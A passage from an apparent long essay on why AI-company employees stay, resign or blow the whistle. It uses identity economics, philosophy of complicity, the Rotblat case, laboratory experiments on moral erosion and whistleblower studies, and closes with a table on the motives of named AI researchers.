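If her only choices are to keep quiet or report the test, she will feel worse about herself either way, but reporting leaves her $20,000 better off than silence. That $20,000 is the I in the rule, so if we ignore pB and E, she reports the test if doing so costs her less than that in lost pay and prospects. Giving him a day is better than either choice, although it won't help if he refuses.

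Her choice also depends on what her team means by loyalty. If the team thinks a loyal colleague stops her teammates from shipping a mistake, the $40,000 cost of reporting the test disappears from the first column. She would then be more likely to report it, even though she is no braver and cares no more about the truth than before. Studies of whistleblowing describe a similar conflict between loyalty and fairness.

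### Learning what you are like from what you do

The evaluator in this example knows what kind of person she is. In a 2011 article, the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole considered people who are less sure. They assumed that people cannot reliably observe their own motives and remember what they did better than why they did it. People therefore judge their own character from their conduct, as a stranger would, which is called self-signalling.

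Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that she is a principled person. She believes a principled person would refuse to sign a misleading report 90% of the time, and an unprincipled person 30% of the time. If she refuses, she should raise her estimate to 75%. If she signs, she should lower it to 12.5%. If she values certainty that she is principled at $40,000, and partial confidence in proportion, the 62.5-point difference between these estimates makes refusing worth $25,000 to her.

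A good excuse reduces that value. Suppose a colleague will sign the report if she doesn't, and she thinks even a principled person would then refuse only 50% of the time. Refusing leaves her estimate at 62.5%, and signing leaves it at about 42%. The refusal is worth only about $8,300 because signing no longer reveals much about her.

Self-signalling also implies that people who are already sure of their principles gain little by proving them to themselves. If the researcher starts out 99% confident, refusing without the excuse is worth only about $2,500 to her. This seems wrong for some of the people who give up the most to dissent, since they tend to sound very sure of themselves. Akerlof and Kranton's model fits them better, because in it the researcher loses by breaking a prescription however confident she is.

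Concern for self-image doesn't always lead to good conduct. *Identity as Self-Image* (Bénabou and Henkel, 2025), a review of the research, links it to selective memory, avoiding information, and moral licensing, in which people treat a good act as permission for a worse one. A researcher who wants to think well of herself might refuse to sign a report she knows is misleading, but she might also avoid opening the file that contains the failed test.

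### George and the weapons laboratory

In both economic models, integrity is something a person enjoys and will give up for a large enough reward. Bernard Williams thought this view misrepresented integrity. In a 1973 essay on utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences, he described George, a chemist who cannot find work. George has small children, and his wife's job is straining the family. An older chemist offers him a well-paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he cannot take it because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that if George refuses, the job will go to a rival who has no such objection and will pursue the research more keenly.

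A utilitarian should tell George to take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would be developed more slowly. Williams thought this was the wrong answer. He also objected to how easily utilitarians reach it, because they treat George's opposition to the weapons as one more preference to add to everyone else's. George has built his life partly around that conviction. If he must abandon it whenever someone more eager would take the job, his actions depend on what other people plan to do and no longer come from his own beliefs. Williams argued that each person has a special responsibility for his own actions.

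George's situation resembles that of a worried researcher being recruited to an AI company's capabilities team. The comparison fits a safety job less well, because George would be developing the weapons, only more slowly than his rival, while a safety researcher might spend her time looking for reasons to delay a release.

Critics of Williams object that the people whom the rival's weapons might kill have no reason to care whether George kept his integrity. A conviction can also be central to someone's life and still be terrible, so integrity alone doesn't show that an act was right. At most, Williams's argument shows that George can refuse without having miscalculated the consequences.

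The older chemist's reply is familiar enough to appear in courses on professional ethics. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (Chiodo, 2026), the notes for a course Chiodo teaches at Cambridge, discusses "If you don't do it, someone else will" and the threat of dismissal as pressures that employers put on staff. Chiodo's heading changes the ending to "someone else might (or might not)". He first warned students about the argument in 2015, at the end of a lecture on the day of a careers fair, and started the course after deciding that nobody else would.

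### Complicity

George's refusal rests on his own convictions. The philosopher Christopher Kutz offered a reason to refuse that also concerns the people harmed. His book *Complicity* (2000) discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that no single crew made much difference, and the firestorm was already burning when many of them dropped their bombs. If people are accountable only for harm that would not have happened without them, almost nobody in the aircraft was accountable for destroying the city.

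Kutz thought that conclusion absurd. He proposed that a person is accountable for what a group does when she intentionally takes part in it, whether or not her own contribution makes a difference. An engineer on a 200-person training team may be unable to change the finished model noticeably, but by Kutz's principle she still shares accountability for the harm it does because she intentionally helped build it.

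This makes replaceability much less important, but it raises other questions. A safety tester also helps the company release its models, since it needs her results before launch. If she intends to stop the dangerous ones, it is hard to say that she shares the aim of her colleagues in sales. But that intention is a less convincing defence if she has reported serious flaws in six models and the company has released all six unchanged.

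Complicity also requires a wrong or a harm. An engineer who thinks AI will cure diseases and poses negligible danger has no reason to consider herself an accomplice, although she could be mistaken about the danger.

### Is it wrong whatever others do?

Zvi applies this kind of reasoning to AI. He says that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should perhaps stop. He says he is not a deontologist (someone who believes certain acts are wrong whatever their results), but that building such a thing "seems rather deontologically evil".

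The argument is that advanced AI might kill everyone, that helping to expose other people to that danger is wrong without an extremely good reason, and that the fact that someone else would do the work is not such a reason. An employee who accepts this should stop doing the work, even if her company replaces her the next day.

The word "might" is one difficulty, because engineers who build dams and aircraft also expose strangers to some risk of death, and few people think they should all resign. The argument is therefore incomplete without a level of risk above which the work becomes wrong. A 20% chance of human extinction from AI is surely above that level, and a one-in-a-billion chance is surely below it. Many AI staff put the chance somewhere in between, so much of their disagreement about what is right comes from disagreement about the facts.

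According to Zvi, Scott Alexander questioned what counts as helping by comparing working at an AI company with using its products, since customers also pay for development. Zvi was appalled by the comparison, because one subscription has only a marginal economic effect, while an engineer actively develops the technology. Kutz's principle also supports the distinction, because someone who pays for help with her emails does not intend to take part in building a superhuman system.

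A more serious objection is that staying might save lives. If an employee could reduce the chance of human extinction by one percentage point by staying, she would save 80 million of the world's eight billion people in expectation. It seems wrong to let them die so that she can avoid complicity. Many philosophers who believe in moral rules accept that a person may break one to prevent a disaster on that scale. Zvi similarly concedes that a cost-benefit analysis must at some point be able to justify doing something wrong, but says that people who do it shouldn't pretend it isn't wrong.

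A defender of the rule can answer that an employee is a poor judge of whether she is an exception, because her salary depends on the answer and nobody can check her figure of one percentage point. This is a reason to demand strong evidence from her before she makes an exception, but it doesn't prove that she is wrong.

### Joseph Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme to build the atomic bomb, before it had produced one. Rotblat was a Pole working in England. He disliked the idea of using science to make such a weapon, but he feared Germany would build one and thought only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using it. He joined the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, in early 1944.

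In a 1985 essay, Rotblat wrote that he was shocked in March 1944 when General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, said over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Late that year, James Chadwick, the head of the British team, told him that the Germans had given up their bomb project, and Rotblat asked to leave. Security officers had compiled a file accusing him of being a spy, most of which he was able to refute. Chadwick asked him not to tell his colleagues why he was going. They were to be told that he was worried about his wife, who was trapped in Poland. He left on Christmas Eve 1944, and the project tested its first bomb the following July.

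His departure is unusually good evidence of an identity-based reason. He had little prospect of slowing the project and could not use his departure to make a statement to the people around him, yet he stopped working on a weapon he no longer thought he could justify. The evidence is imperfect because he really was worried about his wife, and his fullest account came 40 years later, when he was well known as a campaigner against nuclear weapons.

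Rotblat's decision also depended on the facts. He worked on the Allied bomb, despite his scruples, while he thought Germany was building one. Similarly, an AI researcher who works at a company only because a more reckless rival is close behind has to keep checking whether the rival is still close. Rotblat wrote that moral scruples did not bother most of the scientists. Among those who had scruples but stayed, the most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others wanted to wait until the war with Japan was over, and some feared for their careers.

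Rotblat later turned to medical physics, helped found the Pugwash conferences on disarmament, and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with them. His departure eventually became influential, but he could not have counted on that in 1944.

### Paying people to let a mouse die

Laboratory experiments can show how people behave when they know that others may do what they refuse to do. The best-known series began with a 2013 study by the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech. According to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*, 124 people saw a picture of a healthy laboratory mouse and a video of how it would die. Each could take €10 and let the mouse be gassed, or refuse the money and save the mouse. Of the 124, 46% took the money. The laboratory had no use for the mice and would normally have killed them, but the experimenters actually kept the ones that people saved.

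Another 72 people bargained in pairs over how to divide €20, and the mouse died if they reached a deal. Of the sellers, 72% accepted €10 or less. When seven buyers and nine sellers competed, 76% did, and the average price of a mouse fell to €5.10, according to The Local's *Mice games reveal why we sell out our morals* (2013). In the University of Bonn's press release *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), Falk suggested that people in a large market can tell themselves that someone else will make the trade if they don't. Szech added that the market made little difference when people traded goods with no moral significance, because nobody needed an excuse.

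If markets have this effect, staff at competing AI companies could come to accept risks that each would reject alone. But the people in the first group had decided once, while those in the markets had bargained for ten rounds. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) tested whether the number of rounds explained the gap. Participants could take up to 20 Swiss francs, but if they did, the experimenters would not donate 60 francs for a leprosy patient's surgery. The table shows how many accepted 10 francs or less at least once.

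| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Two people bargain | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Bargaining made almost no difference in a single round, and the gap of about five points over ten rounds could easily be chance. Repetition made a large difference, partly because ten rounds give people ten opportunities to lapse. When Bartling and colleagues used each person's median price instead of the lowest, the ten-round figures fell to about 57%, still well above the one-round figures. The people who never changed their price were no more selfish than those who decided once. The others may have felt that a good decision in one round entitled them to a worse one in the next.

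For AI staff, this suggests that repetition may matter more than competition. A researcher who refuses to approve a weak safety report in March can approve a similar one in June, partly because she still feels good about having refused the first.

### When one refusal is not enough

In Falk and Szech's first experiment, anyone who refused the money saved a mouse. An employee who refuses a task often prevents nothing, because a colleague does it instead. Falk, Neuber and Szech studied this kind of situation in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2019). They put 128 people into groups of eight, with eight mice per group. Each person could take €10 or refuse it, and all eight mice died if anyone in the group took it.

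In the groups, 58.6% took the money, compared with 46.0% of people who decided alone, and every mouse in the groups died. The 46.0% figure seems to come from the same 124 people as in the 2013 study, so it does not independently confirm that result. The difference between groups and individuals was barely statistically significant. However, Falk and colleagues found a larger difference when they replaced the mice with donations to a charity for children with cancer. Of the people who decided alone, 39.7% kept €10 instead of having €15 go to the charity. In groups, where one selfish choice destroyed the whole group's donation, 58.3% kept the money.

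Falk and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Let the value of €10 to a person be 1, let c be how much the deaths of the mice would bother her, and let b be her estimate of the chance that everyone else in the group will refuse. If she takes the money, she gets 1 − c. If she refuses, the mice still die with probability 1 − b, so she gets −(1 − b)c. She takes the money when

c ≤ 1/b

A participant who is sure that her choice is decisive takes the money only if the deaths bother her no more than losing €10 would. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that it is decisive, she takes the money as long as they bother her no more than losing €100 would. Consistent with this, participants who thought they were more likely to be decisive were less likely to take the money.

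Among participants who were certain that their choice would make no difference, 17.9% still turned down the money. The experimenters paid everyone in sealed envelopes, so nobody else could tell who had refused. Because refusing was private and changed nothing, these refusals are about as close as an experiment can get to choices made purely for reasons of identity. A few may have been mistakes, and giving up €10 is much easier than giving up a career.

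Falk and Szech (2016) found in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, an earlier version of the research, that over 30% of participants gave up some money to avoid knowing exactly what part they had played in a killing, presumably to protect their self-image. A manager who divides an unpleasant task among six people may be giving them the same protection, whether she means to or not.

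In these experiments, a task is stopped only if everyone refuses, which is much less likely in a large team. If each person has a 90% chance of refusing, everyone in a group of eight will refuse 43% of the time, but everyone in a group of 100 will refuse only about once in 37,000 attempts. However, a company can't usually train a frontier model with one willing engineer, so if 90 of the 100 refused, the project would probably stop or slow down a lot. The experiments are therefore more relevant to tasks that any one employee can do, such as signing a report, than to building the model.

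People were also less willing to give up the money after a donation had been lost. When the experimenters reran the charity version after participants had learned that someone in their group had destroyed the donation, the share who kept the money rose by another 12.5 points, but it barely changed among people who decided alone. In another version, participants chose one after another and could see the earlier choices. Once somebody had destroyed the donation, about 95% of those who followed kept the money. An employee who hears that the release decision is final is in much the same position.

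### Competitors who can take the whole market

In the 2013 market experiment, each person could trade only one mouse, so a seller who refused could still prevent a death. But companies can usually serve more customers when a competitor withdraws. *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, by Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, compared both kinds of market in experiments where each trade cancelled a donation for measles vaccines. When each participant could supply the whole market, 83% tried to make trades that earned them a tiny profit and did comparatively large harm, compared with 16% when each could trade only one unit.

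Participants thought the trades about equally inappropriate in every market, and they traded even though they knew most people would disapprove. People with average moral preferences behaved just as badly when they traded among themselves, so the difference didn't come only from a few ruthless traders. Participants also traded more when Ziegler and colleagues led them to believe that more of the others were trading.

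Rival AI companies resemble the market in which anyone can supply everyone, since a customer who can't get a model from one company can often get a similar one from another. Executives at all of them could therefore sincerely believe a release is reckless and still approve it. The comparison fits a company with a long technical lead less well, because no one else can yet supply what it is holding back.

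### When people accept the excuse

Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir tested whether moral norms stop people from excusing a selfish act on the grounds that someone else would otherwise do it. In the 2017 version of *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, they reported that people did not use this excuse when a social norm marked the act as immoral. Without such a norm, people were more likely to act selfishly if someone else would otherwise have done so. The published version (2023) is more cautious, presenting the results as consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse. This caution seems right, since the traders in Ziegler and colleagues' experiment had a norm and broke it.

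The AI industry has a clear norm against faking test results but no agreed norm against training a more powerful model. If Bartling and Özdemir are right, "someone else will do it" should persuade fewer employees to fake a test than to join a training run. That would be consistent with the large number of people who keep building models they consider dangerous.

The excuse may also change what people think is normal. In a preregistered study of consumers, Danzer and Holzmann found that it affected how common and socially acceptable participants thought selfish behaviour was, and made it morally easier for them to behave selfishly. Outsiders may accept the excuse too. In *If not me, then who?*, Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) study how responsible people hold someone depending on how easily she could be replaced.

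### A company to believe in

An employee at an ordinary company might excuse work she dislikes by reasoning that someone else would do it if she didn't. A similar argument is part of the reason Anthropic exists. The company has publicly described its strategy as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for developers who care about safety to be at the frontier. An employee who believes this can see building the model as the responsible thing to do.

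Her identity-based reasons may then favour staying. In the earlier example, the evaluator's loyalty to her colleague conflicted with her duty as a scientist. But if she thinks a responsible scientist belongs at the most careful company, both categories give her reason to stay, and I is negative for resigning. She may also see a colleague's resignation as a betrayal, because it weakens the company she thinks protects the public from less careful developers.

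She may also resent the criticism for a more personal reason. Akerlof and Kranton mention that other suburban housewives ostracised Betty Friedan for writing *The Feminine Mystique*, which criticised their way of life. A researcher who resigns and calls the company reckless similarly criticises everyone who still works there. But not everyone reacts with resentment. Two Anthropic employees, for example, publicly agreed with Jacob Coxon.

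Alberto describes staff who would rather be doing anything else but go to work because they believe that, without them, AI will kill everyone. He expects them to leave eventually, when they see that the danger isn't shrinking despite their efforts and ask themselves why they are there. He may underestimate how hard that question is to ask. Someone who joined a company for its mission and decides that the mission has failed must also conclude that she has spent years helping to build something dangerous. Self-signalling gives her a reason to put off that conclusion, which grows stronger the longer she has worked there.

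A company's mission can also encourage dissent. An employee who believes her company is supposed to be more careful than its competitors can hold it to that standard, and she may be angrier about a skipped test than someone who joined only for the salary. She is likely to object before she considers leaving, as Hirschman expected of loyal members.

### Motivated reasoning on both sides

People who want to stay at an AI company have an incentive to believe that their work makes a large difference to safety and that leaving would make no difference to the AI race, because these beliefs make staying look responsible. Both can be true of a safety researcher with rare skills. But an engineer on a capabilities team should be suspicious if she thinks a replacement would do the same harm she does but couldn't do the same good.

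People who leave also have convenient beliefs. Someone who has just given up a fortune will want to think that the company was dangerous and that her resignation mattered. She may remember the meetings in which managers ignored her and forget the ones in which they listened. If she was exhausted or had lost interest in the work, saying that she left on principle is more flattering. Critics outside the companies can also enjoy feeling innocent, without having given anything up.

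Such errors can also arise without motivated reasoning. In the charity experiment, people in groups greatly overestimated their chance of being decisive, although a lower estimate would have given them a better excuse to keep the money. Falk and colleagues also asked 87 uninvolved people to estimate the chance, and their answers were about the same, so the participants seem to have misjudged the odds honestly.

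An employee can check some of her beliefs against evidence she did not choose. If she is staying because she thinks her replacement would be less careful, she can look at the last five people her team hired. If she is leaving because she thinks a resignation will change the company's policy, she can look at what the company did after the last five resignations.

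## What the evidence shows about motives

People who act against their employer usually say they did so on principle, but this is hard to check. A whistleblower has reason to hide a grudge, because admitting it would make her charges easier for the company to dismiss. She may also sincerely believe she acted on principle even if a grudge motivated her. Asking people what they would do is not much more reliable. Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019), in *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*, note that people overstate their willingness to report wrongdoing, and cite a laboratory study in which only 9.4% of participants reported wrongdoing when they had the chance.

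The right people to study are also hard to find. Journalists write about whistleblowers whose disclosures made news, and seldom hear of colleagues who saw the same thing and kept quiet. Suppose 87% of the whistleblowers in a study felt a moral concern. That concern would explain a good deal about who spoke if only 30% of their silent colleagues felt it. If 87% of the colleagues felt it too, it wouldn't explain who spoke, and the difference may have been savings or luck.

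### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied whistleblowers' motives to help governments design an office that would receive tips about AI companies. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and at the Government Accountability Project, a Washington group that works with whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries, most commonly intelligence and energy.

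Beri typically spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, reading interviews, news reports and academic work to fill in 58 fields. To avoid simply accepting what whistleblowers said about themselves, he compared several people's accounts and considered what each person stood to gain. When the evidence for a motive was thin, he marked it as unclear. The lower bound for each motive counts the unclear cases as "no", and the upper bound counts them as "yes".

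| Motive | Present | Absent | Unclear | Possible share of the 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | 26 | 0 | 4 | 87–100% |
| Grudge | 10 | 11 | 9 | 33–63% |
| Financial | 8 | 22 | 0 | 27% |
| Protection or anonymity | 8 | 19 | 3 | 27–37% |
| Social gain, such as fame | 1 | 19 | 10 | 3–37% |

Most of the whistleblowers had more than one motive. Between 7% and 37% acted for moral reasons alone, and at least a third had a grudge along with a cause or some other motive. The 3% figure for social gain could be higher, because in a third of the cases Beri could not tell whether the whistleblower had hoped for fame or a good reputation.

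Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, most commonly harassment or unjust dismissal, and at least four people received death threats. Reporting harmed the careers of 43% to 57%, made little or no difference to 23% to 40%, and helped 17% to 30%. Erin Brockovich, who exposed water pollution by a Californian utility, received $2.5 million from the settlement and became a well-known campaigner. Few people could count on such rewards in advance, so her case is weak evidence of how much whistleblowers expected to lose.

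The main limits Beri and Baker acknowledge are that all 30 people got their information out, the cases are famous, and the sample is small. The focus on famous cases probably explains why only four of the 30 sought anonymity, since anonymous sources make less memorable news. If 26 of 30 randomly chosen cases show a moral motive, the share on the full lists could plausibly be between about 70% and 95%. The results also depend on one person's reading of each case, and a moral motive is easier to find than a selfish one because whistleblowers mention it in interviews.

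None of this data comes from AI laboratories. The most common wrongdoing in the sample was fraud and safety violations, and in 80% of cases the wrongdoing was still going on. Someone who reports a fraud can point to a law and an injured party, whereas an AI researcher who objects to a lawful training run has to persuade people that a danger exists at all. The motives that sustain people who report fraud may not sustain that researcher.

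### Whistleblowers in the drug industry

The label "moral" covers both an employee who wants to protect patients and one who can't bear to be part of a fraud, so it doesn't distinguish instrumental reasons from identity-based ones. Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010) used finer categories in *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*. They identified 42 whistleblowers from 17 US cases settled between 2001 and 2009 and interviewed 26 of them, 22 of whom had worked for the company they reported.

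Eleven whistleblowers said they acted out of integrity, seven wanted to protect the public or help others, seven wanted justice, and five feared they would take the blame for the fraud themselves. Some gave more than one reason. One who had worried about a drug's dangers said that if it had been a cream for diaper rash, "I don't know that I would've been so idealistic and bold and brave". She cared less about stopping a less damaging fraud, which is how B works in the rule. Another thought his company's offence was technical and that his colleagues could live with it, but taking part "so filled me with shame" that he could not. A smaller B made little difference to him, so his reason looks identity-based.

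All 26 whistleblowers stood to gain financially. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf and receive 15% to 25% of what the government recovers. The 26 received between $100,000 and $42 million each, with a median of $3 million after fees and taxes, yet all of them said the money had not motivated the lawsuit. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2011) found this "difficult to accept" and cited Ven-a-Care, a small Florida company whose share of drug-fraud settlements in December 2010 was $155.6 million.

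Ven-a-Care is a poor guide to employees, because it had no job at the drug companies to lose. Only two of the 22 insiders Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed still worked in the industry after their cases settled. Of all 26 whistleblowers interviewed, 13 reported stress-related health problems, and most thought the payment small compared with the time and the damage to their careers. How the lawsuits began is better evidence of motive, since people can regret a bargain they made for money. Only six whistleblowers set out to use the law that pays rewards. The rest came to it after consulting a lawyer about something else, such as unfair treatment at work, or because family or friends encouraged them to sue. Of the 22 insiders, 18 had first tried to fix the problem inside the company, where there was no reward.

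### Fairness against loyalty

Interviews cannot show whether a value caused someone to act. *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* (Waytz, Dungan and Young, 2013) reports five studies with online workers. The researchers tried to change people's values slightly to see whether their behaviour would change too.

In the first study, 83 people said how likely they would be to report various offences, from taking $1 out of a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. Those who valued fairness over loyalty were more willing to report. The correlation was 0.28, so the difference in values accounted for about 8% of the variation in their answers.

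In the next two studies, Waytz and colleagues randomly assigned people to write about why fairness matters more than loyalty, or the reverse. Among 142 people, those who wrote in favour of fairness averaged 4.98 out of 7 for willingness to report wrongdoing, compared with 4.47 for the others, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 151 people, the difference was 0.36 standard deviations. In the first of these studies, the essays hardly affected willingness to report a stranger, but willingness to report a family member averaged 4.44 in the fairness group and 3.56 in the loyalty group. Loyalty therefore seems to restrain people most when they are close to the wrongdoer, which matters in an industry where colleagues are often friends.

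Another 135 people recalled a time when they had or had not reported someone they knew. On a ten-point scale, those who had reported rated fairness 7.98 and loyalty 4.72 as reasons for their decision. Those who had kept quiet rated fairness 4.51 and loyalty 7.55. Some of them could have kept quiet out of fear and cited loyalty because it sounds better.

The last study measured behaviour. After writing an essay on fairness or loyalty among online workers, 157 people saw a careless piece of work, supposedly by the previous participant, and could recommend that the researchers bar that person from future studies. The fairness group averaged 4.36 out of 7 and the loyalty group 3.72, a difference of 0.37 standard deviations. That is a respectable effect for a few minutes of writing, but participants had nothing to lose by reporting a stranger online. A senior engineer with unvested shares and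 friends on the team faces a much harder choice, and an essay might not influence her.

### Federal employees who spoke and who stayed silent

The survey that Dungan and colleagues analysed is valuable because it includes people who saw wrongdoing and did not report it. In 2010 a US government board that protects the civil service asked 71,970 federal employees about their work, and 42,020 replied. Of these, 3,770 said they had personally seen or obtained direct evidence of illegal or wasteful activity in the past year. Dungan and colleagues compared 1,764 who had told someone able to act on it with 1,312 who had told nobody.

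Dungan and colleagues grouped the survey questions into 14 factors, such as job satisfaction and fear of reprisal, and tested which ones predicted reporting when considered together. Concern for people beyond the organisation was the strongest positive predictor. Each extra point on its five-point scale multiplied the odds of reporting by 1.32, which would raise the chance from the overall average of 57% to about 64%. Each extra point of concern about loyalty multiplied the odds by 0.88, which would lower the chance from 57% to about 54%. The loyalty result weakened when they also accounted for how often the wrongdoing occurred and how much money it involved.

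Both scales measure more than their names suggest. One statement in the concern scale is that the employee would "go to bat for the rights of others" even at the risk of ridicule. Agreeing with it is close to saying that she is the sort of person who reports things, so people who had already reported something could hardly disagree. The loyalty scale includes worry about damaging relationships with co-workers, which is partly a private cost, so it mixes C with I.

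Fear of reprisal predicted what employees said they would do in future, but not whether they had actually reported. This suggests that studies of intentions can be wrong about how the risk of retaliation affects reporting. Retaliation may still deter people, though, because employees who attached more importance to confidentiality and protection were less likely to have reported.

Dungan and colleagues asked 150 US workers about their values before mentioning whistleblowing, so that the workers would be less likely to adjust their answers to fit their past conduct. Of 14 factors, only concern for others and loyalty predicted whether workers said they would report wrongdoing. Yet when asked what would matter most to their colleagues, the workers ranked concern for others ninth and loyalty eleventh, well below protection from reprisal. Outsiders who assume that a critic must be after money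 or attention may also be underestimating these motives.

### Why motives matter to a regulator

Heyes and Kapur (2009), in *An economic model of whistle-blower policy*, asked how readily a regulator should follow up tips and how heavily it should punish the firms it catches through them. They modelled how employees would behave under competing psychological theories of whistleblowing, and found that the best policy depends on which theory is right. In general, the regulator should neither impose the largest possible penalties nor routinely pursue every complaint, even if pursuing complaints costs nothing.

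An invented example shows why motives could matter. Three employees would each lose $50,000 by reporting the same firm. Ann wants to stop the harm, and stopping it is worth $100,000 to her. Ben would pay $60,000 to have a clear conscience, whatever the regulator does. Carl dislikes his boss and gets satisfaction worth $10,000 from every $1 million he expects the firm to pay.

If the regulator follows up one tip in five, Ann's report is worth only $20,000 to her and she keeps quiet. If it follows up four in five, her report is worth $80,000 and she comes forward. Ben reports in both cases. Carl keeps quiet when the fine is $5 million, because even at the higher rate he expects the firm to pay only $4 million. If the fine rises to $10 million, he reports, perhaps on weak evidence. A regulator whose informants resemble Ann should focus on following up tips, while one whose informants resemble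 Carl should worry that larger fines will bring in worse tips.

### Whether rewards displace conscience

Paying people to report adds a financial benefit to the left side of the rule, but it may also reduce I, an effect psychologists call crowding out. Suppose reporting costs an employee $50,000 and a clear conscience is worth $55,000 to her, so she would report without a reward. If a $10,000 reward makes reporting feel like a transaction and cuts the value of her clear conscience to $35,000, her total benefit falls to $45,000 and she stays silent. A $3 million reward would easily outweigh that loss. Crowding out is a bigger danger with small rewards, or with large ones that people don't expect to receive.

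Whistleblowers can have little chance of receiving a financial award. Beri and Baker report that the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people. At that rate, the expected value of a $3 million award is about $5,600 per informant, though someone with good evidence has a much better chance.

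Experiments disagree about whether rewarding people for reporting wrongdoing crowds out their moral motives. Wallmeier's 2023 review, as Beri and Baker summarise it, found that rewards make people more likely to report but that the evidence on crowding out conflicts. In a laboratory experiment, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo's *Motivating Whistleblowers* found that rewards significantly increased reporting and did not substantially crowd out the motives that came from expecting others' approval or disapproval. *Hijacking the Moral Imperative* describes an experiment in which financial incentives discouraged reporting in certain contexts.

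Iwasaki, a legal scholar, sees no good reason to worry that rewards for reporting breaches of environmental law to the authorities will lead employees to skip internal channels. He argues that most people care about others to some degree, and that such people respond to these rewards but still want to raise problems internally.

Beri and Baker conclude that the benefits of rewards seem to outweigh the risks. They recommend paying AI whistleblowers, perhaps a larger share than the Commission pays because these employees may give up such lucrative careers. Only four people in their sample had used a legal process that could have paid them, so the share with financial motives, 27%, might have been higher if more of them had been eligible for a reward. But a reward paid out of a fine would not help an employee who objects to lawful conduct.

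### Tests that could separate the reasons

What people do when their circumstances change can be better evidence of their motives than what they say. The table shows how an employee might behave if one kind of reason mattered far more to her than the other two.

| | Mainly instrumental | Mainly expressive | Mainly identity-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her chance of success falls to zero | She gives up or tries another way | She goes ahead | She goes ahead |
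| The act becomes more expensive | She accepts the cost if it buys enough influence | She accepts it if the sacrifice adds to what she means | She may accept it even if nobody will ever know |
| She could act anonymously | She does, unless her name makes the warning more credible | She prefers to use her name | She doesn't mind either way |
| She can choose whom to tell | She tells whoever can change the decision | She tells the people she wants to hear her | She may tell nobody |
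| She can choose when to act | She acts while the decision is open | She acts when the occasion calls for a response | She acts when someone asks her to take part |

The first test is decisive only if she believes her chance of success is zero or close to it, because someone who values the result enough may act for instrumental reasons even when success is unlikely.

People's motives are easiest to tell apart when they could have avoided part of the cost. Suppose two researchers each give up $100,000 by leaving a month early. One tells reporters about the money and the other tells nobody. The first may be trying to make her warning more credible or her protest more meaningful. Neither explanation fits the second. She probably couldn't stand another month of the work, though she may have just been exhausted.

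Whether an employee reports inside or outside her organisation may be better evidence about the organisation than about her. In the federal survey, moral concerns did not predict which people chose. Those who thought their organisation was fair, or who said it had taught them about reporting, were more likely to report inside. A sequence of attempts is more informative, because someone who moves to a new audience after the last one ignored her is behaving as if she wants a result. Half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample first reported internally, but at least 83% ended up reporting to an outside party.

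Timing is also ambiguous evidence of motive. Ten of the 22 insiders in the drug-industry study came across the fraud after joining a new company, and another six after a promotion. An employee who speaks up soon after arriving may have weaker loyalties than her colleagues, or may be seeing the practice for the first time.

Anger can also make people act without weighing the consequences. One drug-company whistleblower said she was "angry they were trying to get me to do something wrong". In *The motivations of external whistleblowers*, Park and Lewis (2019) treat emotion as a separate motive, alongside morality and the weighing of costs and benefits.

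A single clue rarely establishes a person's motive. Suppose 60% of people with instrumental reasons would speak just before a vote, and 40% of people with expressive reasons would too. An observer who initially thought the two kinds of reason equally likely should raise her estimate that the reason was instrumental to only 60% when someone speaks at that time. A second independent clue of the same strength would raise it to 69%, and a third to 77%.

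### Applying the tests to AI staff

These tests can be applied only roughly to AI cases because public information is limited. The third column gives the interpretation that best fits what the person did, and the last column gives something that remains open.

| Case | What the person did | Best fit | What we cannot infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Risked vested shares to stay free to criticise, before he knew what he would say | Identity-based, or instrumental if he wanted to keep his options open | Whether he would have refused if sure to lose the shares |
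| William Saunders | Signed OpenAI's exit agreement, then spoke after it said it would not enforce it | Any; cost affected what he did | Why he wanted to speak |
| Joshua Achiam | Criticised OpenAI mildly under his own name and kept his job | Expressive or instrumental | What he had already said internally |
| Mrinank Sharma | Posted a farewell with few specifics, then declined publicity | Expressive or identity-based | What he had tried to change from inside |
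| Zoë Hitzig | Proposed three alternatives to OpenAI's advertising plan in a newspaper | Instrumental | Whether she would have left without expecting any effect |
| Jacob Coxon | Left before his shares vested and cited the loss as a reason to believe him | Instrumental | How much he gave up |
| Josh Engels | Moved to an outside evaluator and explained why two weeks later | Instrumental | How much he valued independence for its own sake |
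| Bilal Chughtai | Left to bring more people into the field and called for coordination | Instrumental | Whether earlier resignations affected his timing |
| Tomek Korbak | By his account, warned colleagues internally for months before OpenAI fired him | Instrumental | Why OpenAI fired him |
| July 2026 signatories | Joined 1,223 others in asking the US government for help | Any | What each would give up |

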